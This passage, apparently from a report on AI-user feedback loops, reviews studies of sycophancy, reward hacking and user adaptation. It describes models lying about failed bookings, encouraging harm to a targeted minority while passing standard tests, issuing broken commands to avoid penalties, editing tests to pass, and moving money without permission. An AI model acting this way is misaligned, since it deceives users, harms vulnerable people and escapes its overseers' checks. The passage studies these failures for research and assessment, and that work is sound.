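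OpenAI changed several things at once, so its evidence does not show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The company also called its explanation an early assessment. Nor does the evidence show a loop running repeatedly. Ratings of earlier answers helped to train one new model, which OpenAI then withdrew. Demonstrating the full loop would require showing that the new model's answers earned more approval and that training on this approval made the next model even more sycophantic.

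### Testing approval as a reward

Meta tested a single approval signal on real users, so its results are easier to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a heart from the user. About 0.1 per cent of messages got one. They then trained three chat models, varying only the weight given to this prediction, and randomly assigned users to them.

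| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A rise of 28 per cent means about 280 more hearts per million messages. Helpfulness fell even though its weight in training stayed the same. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had not finished, because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Han and colleagues measured one trip round the loop, from hearts to a new model to more hearts. They did not report training another model on the new hearts, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would grow.

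Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between responses, then uses it to train the language model. People's choices don't always favour agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that if the second step changes the language model only slightly, it makes the model more sycophantic when responses that agree with a user's false claim have a higher average reward than responses that correct it.

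Shapira and colleagues checked this condition on public reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a chat model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less common on the rest. The same reward model can therefore drive a reinforcing loop on some questions and a balancing loop on others, and an average over all questions may hide both.

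Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but do not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because someone who believes a false claim will tend to think that an answer agreeing with it is correct. Thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so they may be especially prone to this bias.

### Repeated training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the loop several times. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the answers. The researchers then trained the Llama model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and used the new version in the next round.

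The model started almost entirely harmless in most settings and learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When a flight-booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and gave higher ratings to good news. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted support for them.

In another experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This kind of harm is hard to find by sampling. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only two with susceptible users, and has a 13 per cent chance of including none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between this model and the original.

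Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data to every round had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

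The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers wrote the rules by which simulated users rewarded harm. The experiments show what a model can learn from such feedback, but they don't measure how many real people give it. The targeting result assumes only that a small minority do, which is much easier to accept.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs a similar loop with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company turns programmers' reactions into rewards for its coding model, Composer, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users kept 2.3 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

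The loop also reinforced behavior that exploited gaps in the reward. At first, the developers discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. The developers then counted these commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it did not write. Its editing rate fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward. With a release every five hours, a team that checked this rate weekly could miss 33 new versions between checks.

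Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they are trying to get work done and will react when a model fails them. This is plausible for code, where a bad edit soon causes trouble, but less so for Williams and colleagues' booking task, where users rate the answer before they can discover that the model lied.

The figure developers watch also matters. An earlier Cursor model, Tab, suggests edits to programmers as they work. Cursor reported that, after similar training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Together, these changes imply only about 1 per cent more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The real benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions. A model's acceptance rate could also rise because it had stopped attempting difficult edits.

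### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Developers often add a term to training that pulls against the reward. They keep a fixed copy of an earlier model, called the reference model, and penalise the new model for moving away from it. In words, training maximises the average reward minus a weight times the drift. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

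Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The weight $\kappa$, which many papers call $\beta$, sets the strength of the penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures drift as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the responses $\pi$ writes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers often estimate it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If $\pi$ gives a token a probability of 0.4 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives it 0.1, the penalty for that token is $\kappa \log 4$, or about $1.4\kappa$.

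The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\kappa}$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time, and the reward for agreeing is 0.5 points higher than for correcting it. With $\kappa = 1$, the trained model agrees 29 per cent of the time. With $\kappa = 0.25$ it agrees 65 per cent of the time, and with $\kappa = 0.1$, 97 per cent. The penalty is a balancing force that pulls the trained model towards the reference model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is good.

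The reference model can also change. If a developer trains with $\kappa = 1$, makes the result the new reference model and trains again on the same reward, agreement rises from 20 per cent to 29, 40, 53 and then 65. Four rounds with this mild penalty produce the same agreement as one round with a penalty a quarter as strong. A company that uses each release as the reference for the next therefore slows the drift but does not limit its total. An assessor should ask which model the penalty is measured against and when the developer last replaced it.

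Replacing the reference can still be useful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that doing so improved results on a summarising task. A fixed reference slows learning, and the paper reports that some recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics problems with known answers.

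How much drift is safe depends on how good the reward is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As chat models trained on the smaller models' scores drifted further, the large model's score first rose and later stalled or fell. Adding the penalty raised the smaller models' score for a given amount of drift but did not measurably raise the large model's score.

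Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of drift depends on the data behind the reward. If $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the permitted drift, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Once the drift $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more drift brings no further improvement and risks exploiting errors in the reward. Doubling the number of comparisons raises $\log M$ by only 0.7, so even a large increase in data allows only a little more drift. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, though a language model again replaced the human judges.

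The penalty can fail altogether if the reward contains rare but enormous errors. Suppose the reference model writes a particular useless response once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. A new model that writes it once in a hundred responses gains about 10 points of average reward and adds only about 0.08 to the drift. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if extreme errors are common enough, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they measured did not seem to have such errors, but they warn that future reward models might.

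*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty "a last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting for sycophancy by subtracting points whenever a response agrees with a false claim. In the example above, subtracting 0.5 points would keep agreement at the original 20 per cent. They prove that this correction prevents an increase in agreement while changing the trained model as little as possible. However, it requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by implying agreement through what it leaves out.

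Ackermann and colleagues propose another alternative, which steers training away from places where a tiny change in the model causes a large change in reward. They argue that the reward is often wrong in such places. In their tests, this method worked better than the reference-model penalty and stopped a small model from fooling the language model that graded its mathematics. But they do not show that it helps when the reward is wrong over a wide, smooth region. A general preference for agreement could well be an error of that kind.

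### Loops that need no retraining

A model can also respond to its own effects while its weights stay fixed. Dean and colleagues describe an AI system as having an internal state that users' behaviour updates. Retraining stores that state in the model's weights. Within a single deployment, the state can be the conversation so far, saved notes or the results of earlier actions, which the model reads before producing its next output. After the GPT-4o incident, for example, OpenAI said ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

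Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) simulated this type of loop in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, a language model wrote Twitter posts and tried to make them more engaging, reading its earlier posts before writing each new version. Over the rounds, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxicity or changed the model. Testing only the first post would have missed most of this.

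Pan and colleagues distinguish this from a loop in which the model changes its plan instead of its text. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might try to pay a bill and get an error because the account has too little money. It may then transfer money from another account without permission. The error message is feedback on the first action, and it makes the agent more likely to do whatever removes the error. Testers can look for such behaviour by deliberately making tools fail and letting the agent continue for many steps.

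An agent's memory can carry mistakes from one task to the next. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task resembles one in memory, the agent tends to produce a similar output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent can repeat the error and save it again, where it can mislead later tasks. Checking outputs before storing them and deleting records that had led to poor results improved performance. Memory acts like training data in this loop, so an assessor can examine it in the same way, by asking which outputs enter it and who checks them.

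### When repeated self-checking helps

Asking a model to check its own answer can form a balancing loop that removes errors, but the model may also replace right answers with wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right, $a$ the chance that a check corrects a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one. After one more check, the share of right answers is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

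If the two chances stay the same, repeated checking moves the share of correct answers toward $a/(a+b)$. Checking improves the answers only if the share starts below that value.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) reports how often a model corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones when it checked its work on difficult mathematics problems. Before the training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 per cent of the problems at the first attempt but only 41.4 per cent after checking. It corrected about 10 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 30 per cent of its right ones, which puts the stable point, where the two changes balance, at only 24 per cent. After training that rewarded successful corrections, it solved 60 per cent at the first attempt and 64.4 per cent after checking, correcting 14.5 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiling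 only 2.3 per cent of its right ones.

Those rates put the new stable point at 86 per cent, but real checking would probably level off well below that, because the errors left after the first check are harder to find. Today's models are much stronger than this one, so the percentages are out of date, but a developer can repeat the calculation for any model by separately counting the wrong answers it corrects and the right answers it spoils.

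Checks that bring in outside information are safer. An agent that rewrites its program only when a test fails will leave a correct program alone, as long as the tests are right. This protection disappears if the agent can edit the tests, because it can then remove the failure without fixing the program.

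## Checking how users respond

Users are an outside check on many AI systems. When they correct a wrong answer, rate it poorly or ignore it, the developer can learn from their reaction. This check is independent only if the output has not already changed the users' judgement. An assessor therefore has to ask how seeing the output changes users, and how that affects what they give the system next. Their clicks, ratings and questions may change, or they may leave and give it nothing.

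Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues point out in *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) that data from real platforms usually record what users chose but not which recommendations influenced them. Researchers therefore rely mostly on experiments and mathematical models, each of which covers only part of the feedback loop.

### How people pick up a system's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one task, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on their 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65.3 per cent of new sets.

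Another 50 people then did the task with the network, giving their own answer to each set before they saw the network's. When working alone beforehand, they had answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the network, they gave that answer 56.3 per cent of the time on average, rising from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. If a coin lands heads 53 per cent of the time and nothing else predicts the result, the best guess is heads every time. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad". It then answered "more sad" for every set. When they trained it on correct answers with the same small skew, its bias stayed at 3 points.

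People did not amplify the bias in this way. In a human-only version, the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people answered "more sad" 54.8 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. The people who then saw these answers did not become more biased.

Beliefs about the source explain part of the difference. Participants changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the network, but in only 17 per cent when told that the network was a person. When the researchers presented human answers as an AI's, participants changed their own answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for answers presented as human.

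The network was trained on answers with a bias of 3.1 points, and the people who then used it showed an average bias of 6.3 points, rising to 11.4 by the end. The gain from one trip round the loop was therefore between two and four. Nobody trained another network on the last group's answers, so the experiment does not show that the bias would have kept growing. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the bias lasts after people stop using the network.

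The same kind of learning can improve people's judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving from left to right, again before seeing an algorithm's answer. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points on average raised people's own bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large. Asking users whether a system has influenced them is therefore a poor test.

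The researchers also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the images showed white men. A group of 100 participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing such images and 38.2 per cent afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

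### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

The network in the face task gave everyone the same answer to the same faces. A chatbot responds to what each user has just said, so a loop can close within a single conversation. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model such a conversation about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

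1. The user voices an opinion. A user who is 70 per cent sure of one view voices it with a probability of 70 per cent, and otherwise voices the opposite view.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts, which the user does not see.
3. The chatbot makes one claim. With probability $\pi$ the reply is sycophantic, which means that the chatbot makes whichever claim best supports the opinion just voiced, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
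4. The user updates their belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The next round starts from the new belief.

The user starts undecided, at 50 per cent. Each fact has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing to the falsehood, so each claim changes the odds by a factor of 1.5. The user becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood after hearing 12 more claims for it than for the truth. Chandra and colleagues call reaching that level within 100 rounds a catastrophic delusional spiral. They simulated 10,000 conversations for each of 11 levels of $\pi$, from 0 to 1.

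In the basic version of the model, the user does not know that the chatbot can be sycophantic. The settings imply that fewer than 1 per cent of users spiral with an impartial chatbot ($\pi = 0$). Even at $\pi = 0.1$ the rate was significantly higher, and it reached 50 per cent with a fully sycophantic chatbot. The chatbot supports whatever the user says rather than favouring the falsehood, so some users quickly become sure of the truth and others of the falsehood.

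Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes random claims instead of sycophantic ones. Its errors ignore the user's view, which breaks the loop. The table gives the chance that the next claim supports the falsehood when $\pi$ is 0.7, worked out from the model's settings. (Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 70 per cent for leading chatbots.)

| Chatbot | User is 50% sure of the falsehood | User is 90% sure of the falsehood |
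| --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Random errors | 47% | 47% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 40% | 53% |
| Sycophantic, may invent facts | 47% | 75% |

For an undecided user, the inventing sycophant is no more misleading than the chatbot with random errors. The difference appears as the user's belief changes. When the chance that a claim supports the falsehood is above 50 per cent, the user's belief moves further towards the falsehood on average. Random errors never raise the chance above 50 per cent, so they mislead users only through bad luck. Even so, if every claim were random, about 23 per cent of users would spiral, compared with 50 per cent for the full sycophant.

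### Why true facts and warnings are not enough

A truthful sycophant reports only true facts, but it chooses which one to report. Each of its two facts has a 40 per cent chance of pointing to the falsehood, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one does ($1 - 0.6^2$). If the user voices the falsehood, a sycophantic reply reports such a fact if there is one. At $\pi = 0.7$, a user who is more than about 80 per cent sure of the falsehood will on average become more sure of it, even though every fact reported is true. The threshold is about 54 per cent for a sycophant that invents facts. Truthfulness therefore helps, but spirals in the simulations were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot, even at $\pi = 0.1$.

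Chandra and colleagues then simulated a warned user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot selects its claims but not how often it does so. This user estimates $\pi$ and the answer together. Spirals became much rarer, but with the inventing sycophant they remained more common than the impartial baseline for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of $\pi$, spirals became less common because the sycophancy was obvious and the user stopped relying on the replies. The truthful sycophant misled warned users more often than the inventing one, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy.

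Warnings do not remove the effect because the user cannot tell whether any particular reply was chosen to please. Ignoring all replies would waste real evidence, so a rational user gives each some weight, and a run of pleasing replies can add up. (At $\pi$ of 0.8 and above, random errors are the more dangerous kind for warned users, because they are harder to detect than constant agreement.)

However, the remaining danger is small. A general rule of probability implies that an undecided reasoner with an accurate picture of the chatbot will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the reasoner thought possible. Chandra and colleagues answer this kind of point by quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is still a million people.

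They also describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist. That limit applies only to people in the same position as the simulated user, who hears only from the chatbot and never stops talking to it. Real users reason less well, but they can ask a friend or end the conversation.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, show in a simpler model how such a loop can lock in. Let $H$ be the log-odds of the false belief, which is zero for an undecided user. For a user with no initial leaning,

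$$\frac{dH}{dt} = aH - 2r\sinh H$$

The first term is the reinforcing loop. Its strength $a$ is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. The second term pulls the user back towards indecision at a rate set by $r$. When $H$ is small, $\sinh H$ is close to $H$, so the belief grows if $a$ is greater than $2r$ and fades if $a$ is less than $2r$. With $r = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, the user ends up about 90 per cent sure of one side or the other.

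Ghosh and colleagues suggest a test based on this. A tester opens several fresh conversations, leans slightly towards a different side in each, and checks whether the chatbot supplies conflicting evidence. Their model isn't backed by user data. It also assumes that flattery barely affects informed users, which excludes the difficulty that Chandra and colleagues found.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

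*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their families' account. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 labels by hand. The model agreed with the human majority on 78 per cent of those labels.

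Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. Most chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy, although the paper gives the share as above 70 per cent in one place and above 80 per cent in another.

Some patterns look like parts of a reinforcing loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. But the order of events isn't enough to establish cause, since a user who plans a long romantic role-play, for example, will produce both romantic messages and a long conversation.

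The sample cannot show how common such spirals are, because people joined the study after being harmed. It also cannot show that sycophancy distinguishes harmful conversations from harmless ones, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a sycophantic chatbot also makes many users more confident of the truth, and such users would have no harm to report. To test the explanation, researchers would need to apply the same codes to logs from people who were not harmed.

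The logs are better evidence of what chatbots do in severe cases. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot responded by discouraging self-harm or pointing to outside help 56 per cent of the time, and by encouraging or assisting self-harm about 10 per cent of the time. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

### People approve of answers that mislead them

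Randomised experiments can separate the effect of sycophancy from the traits of people who seek it out. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

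| Effect of sycophantic replies, compared with critical ones | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of letters after critical replies, compared with 50 per cent after sycophantic ones.

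Despite this, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. In the live conversations, they were also 13 per cent more willing to use the chatbot again. These ratings don't create a balancing loop, which would need users to give misleading answers lower scores. Training on such ratings can reinforce sycophancy, as in the training experiments described earlier.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison lacks a neutral condition, which they left out because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the gap may therefore come from critical replies making people doubt themselves, and the experiments do not show how much. They also measured what people intended to do after one exchange, which is much less than the "dependence" in the paper's title suggests.

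Evidence on longer use is harder to interpret. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial with 981 participants in which people who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

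### When users correct a system or stop trusting it

People correct themselves when nothing interferes. In Glickman and Sharot's first group, who worked alone, "more sad" answers fell from 56.7 per cent in the first block to 51.9 per cent in the remaining blocks. This self-correction is a balancing force within each person, but the biased network's influence overcame it in other participants.

The system also has to record a user's correction for the developer to learn of it. If someone corrects a chatbot's draft in another program, the developer sees only a finished conversation and may count it as a success.

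Loss of trust is a less reliable balancing force than it seems. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much. Chandra and colleagues mention two users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. An assessor who finds that trust in a system has fallen should still check whether people have stopped acting on what it tells them.

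### Crowding the recommended road

If a traffic app sends every driver to the emptier of two roads, that road fills up and the advice becomes wrong. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested this in a game with two identical roads. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on the same road, so an even split gives everyone 60 minutes. They ran the game with groups of 50 AI agents, all using the same small GPT model, and with groups of 20 people.

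| Daily message to every driver | AI agents, average trip | People, average trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96 minutes | Not tested |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 minutes | Not tested |
| The same, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to it | 95 minutes | 62 minutes |

Even without a message, the agents knew their own recent travel times. In one run, 29 of them were on the slower road. All 29 switched while most of the others stayed, which put 48 on the same road. From then on, nearly everyone switched every day. The correction in this balancing loop is far too strong, as in the retraining example, where the swings widened.

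The warning had the opposite effect. The agents avoided the emptier road because they expected others to take it, and about 96 per cent of them stayed on the crowded one. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut their trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching, but they rarely did, even after 100 rounds. Agents built on two other companies' models also shifted towards avoiding the emptier road, but did not get stuck.

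People kept the roads balanced under both messages. Some regularly took the road that had been less crowded and others regularly avoided it, and these habits lasted through the session. Ezaki and colleagues think this variety may explain the balance, but they did not test it separately. If they are right, a population can correct an imbalance even when many of its members guess wrong, as long as they do not all guess the same way.

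Real navigation services may reduce that variety. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from several commercial services. When all drivers followed a service's advice, they used 4 to 14 per cent fewer road segments than when none did. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell when few drivers used a service, but for most services the benefit faded once 60 to 80 per cent of drivers used it. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps were 9 per cent higher than without any service, while in Milan some services still cut emissions by about a fifth at full use.

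The simulation used routes based on typical traffic, not live conditions, so it includes the crowding but leaves out the balancing loop in which a service detects a jam and sends the next drivers elsewhere. That loop could relieve the jam, or move it from road to road if the information arrives late.

Even perfect balancing need not give the best result, because responses that are sensible for each person can settle at a stable point that is worse for everyone. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) uses Braess's paradox, which has two routes and a shortcut between them. Each route has one stretch that always takes 1 unit of time and one whose time equals the share of drivers on it. If half of the drivers take each route, everyone needs 1.5 units. The shortcut takes no time and joins the two stretches that can get crowded, so the first driver to use it needs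 only about 1 unit. Others follow until everyone uses it and needs 2 units, and nobody can save time by switching back.

### Adapting to a predictable system or a published rule

People also learn to exploit a system that behaves predictably. Ezaki and colleagues put 5 people in a game with 15 of the warned AI agents. In rounds 2 to 5, 62 per cent of the people's choices were for the road that the agents avoided. In the last ten rounds, 95 per cent were. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, and the agents' trips averaged 80. The average for the whole group was 71 minutes, much better than the 96 minutes for a group made up only of agents, so the people's adaptation was a balancing force. However, nearly all of the delay fell on the agents and anyone they might have represented.

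Adapting to a published rule usually takes money or effort. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) treats it as a game in which an institution announces a rule and applicants then change the features it measures if the benefit is large enough. Suppose a lender accepts scores of 50 or more, and applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 10 points to get a loan, for instance by opening accounts they do not need. Everyone with a true score of 40 or more now gets a loan. If the lender raises the cutoff to 60, it again accepts exactly the people whose true score is at least 50.

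The loop has restored the lender's accuracy, but applicants with true scores between 50 and 60 must now pay for points to get a loan they already deserved. If poorer applicants can afford only 5 points, those with true scores between 50 and 55 can no longer get the loan. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that any gain the institution makes by anticipating such behaviour increases the burden on qualified applicants.

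A Colombian welfare programme is a real example, although it used a fixed formula rather than a learned model. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a poverty score on which households below 47 points qualified for benefits. After the government released the formula to local officials, the number of households just below the cutoff jumped sharply, and a gap appeared in the distribution at the threshold. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials did much of the manipulation. An assessor who looks only at applicants' behaviour could miss this manipulation, because the people who enter the data may also have reasons to change them.

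As with the college applicants described earlier, higher scores alone do not show whether people have really improved. The lender would have to check whether borrowers who raised their scores also repay more often.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Leaving looks like a balancing response, because a bad service loses customers. It can nevertheless reinforce an error, as in the speech recogniser example, and the departing users' complaints disappear along with their data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the number of users in group $k$ as

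$$n_k(t+1) = n_k(t)\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the model's error for that group, $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, which falls as the error grows, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The developer retrains on whoever is present. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that minimising the average error can make this system unstable, so that a model that begins by serving both groups equally well can end up serving one of them badly.

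Suppose a model has one setting between 0 and 1. It serves group A best at 0 and group B best at 1, and each group's error is the squared distance between the setting and that group's ideal. The setting with the lowest average error equals group B's share of the users. Each quarter, 100 newcomers join each group, and each group loses a share of its users equal to 0.4 times its error. With 1,000 users in each group, the setting is 0.5, both groups lose 10 per cent a quarter, and the newcomers exactly replace them.

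This balance is unstable, because a small gap between the groups grows by about 10 per cent a quarter. If group B starts with 900 users instead of 1,000, five years of quarterly retraining have this effect:

| | Start | After five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users in group A | 1,000 | 1,350 |
| Users in group B | 900 | 707 |
| Error for group B | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average error for all current users | 0.25 | 0.23 |

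The average error falls while group B's error rises by more than half. If users complain in proportion to the error they experience, complaints per user fall too, so the service appears to the developer to be slowly improving. Group B eventually shrinks towards 250 users, most of them recent arrivals who have not left yet.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested a text autocomplete system on real people. A training method that guards against high error in any sizeable group made minority users more satisfied than ordinary training did. This supports the link from training to satisfaction, but the prediction that users leave in the long run comes from the mathematical model.

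Common fairness rules may not stop the loop. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Khaliligarekani and colleagues, 2019) shows that a developer can apply such a rule at every round and still lose one group entirely. For example, a rule that equalises acceptance rates does not necessarily equalise the experiences that make people stay or leave.

The outcome also depends on whether people can switch to another service. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2024) study users who move between several services, each of which retrains on its current users. They prove that every stable outcome is segmented, with each group of users at a single service, and that under mild conditions the best outcome for users overall is stable. In the example above, a second service could move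 to a setting of 1 and serve group B perfectly. People who give up on a public agency's only benefits website have no alternative, and the agency may never learn why their applications stopped.

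## Measuring a loop in a running system

Suppose applications to a public benefits website fall for two years. Poor service may be driving people away in a reinforcing loop, or unemployment may have fallen, so fewer people need benefits. Either cause can produce the same decline, and tracking applications for another year will not show which one is responsible.

Matias and Wright point out that political polarisation in the United States predates ranking algorithms, and that powerful politicians and media companies who benefit from conflict help to maintain it. A rise in polarisation after platforms adopted ranked feeds is therefore weak evidence that the feeds caused it.

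An AI system can cause a trend that is not part of a loop. Measuring a loop requires evidence that the system's output affects people's behaviour and that this behaviour in turn affects the output. Most field experiments measure only the first effect.

### Study designs, from logs to whole regions

The designs below run roughly from the weakest evidence about cause in a real system to the strongest.

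| Design | What it can establish | What it costs | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | The order of events, and a rough strength if nothing else changes | Little for the developer, but outsiders rarely get access | Outside causes |
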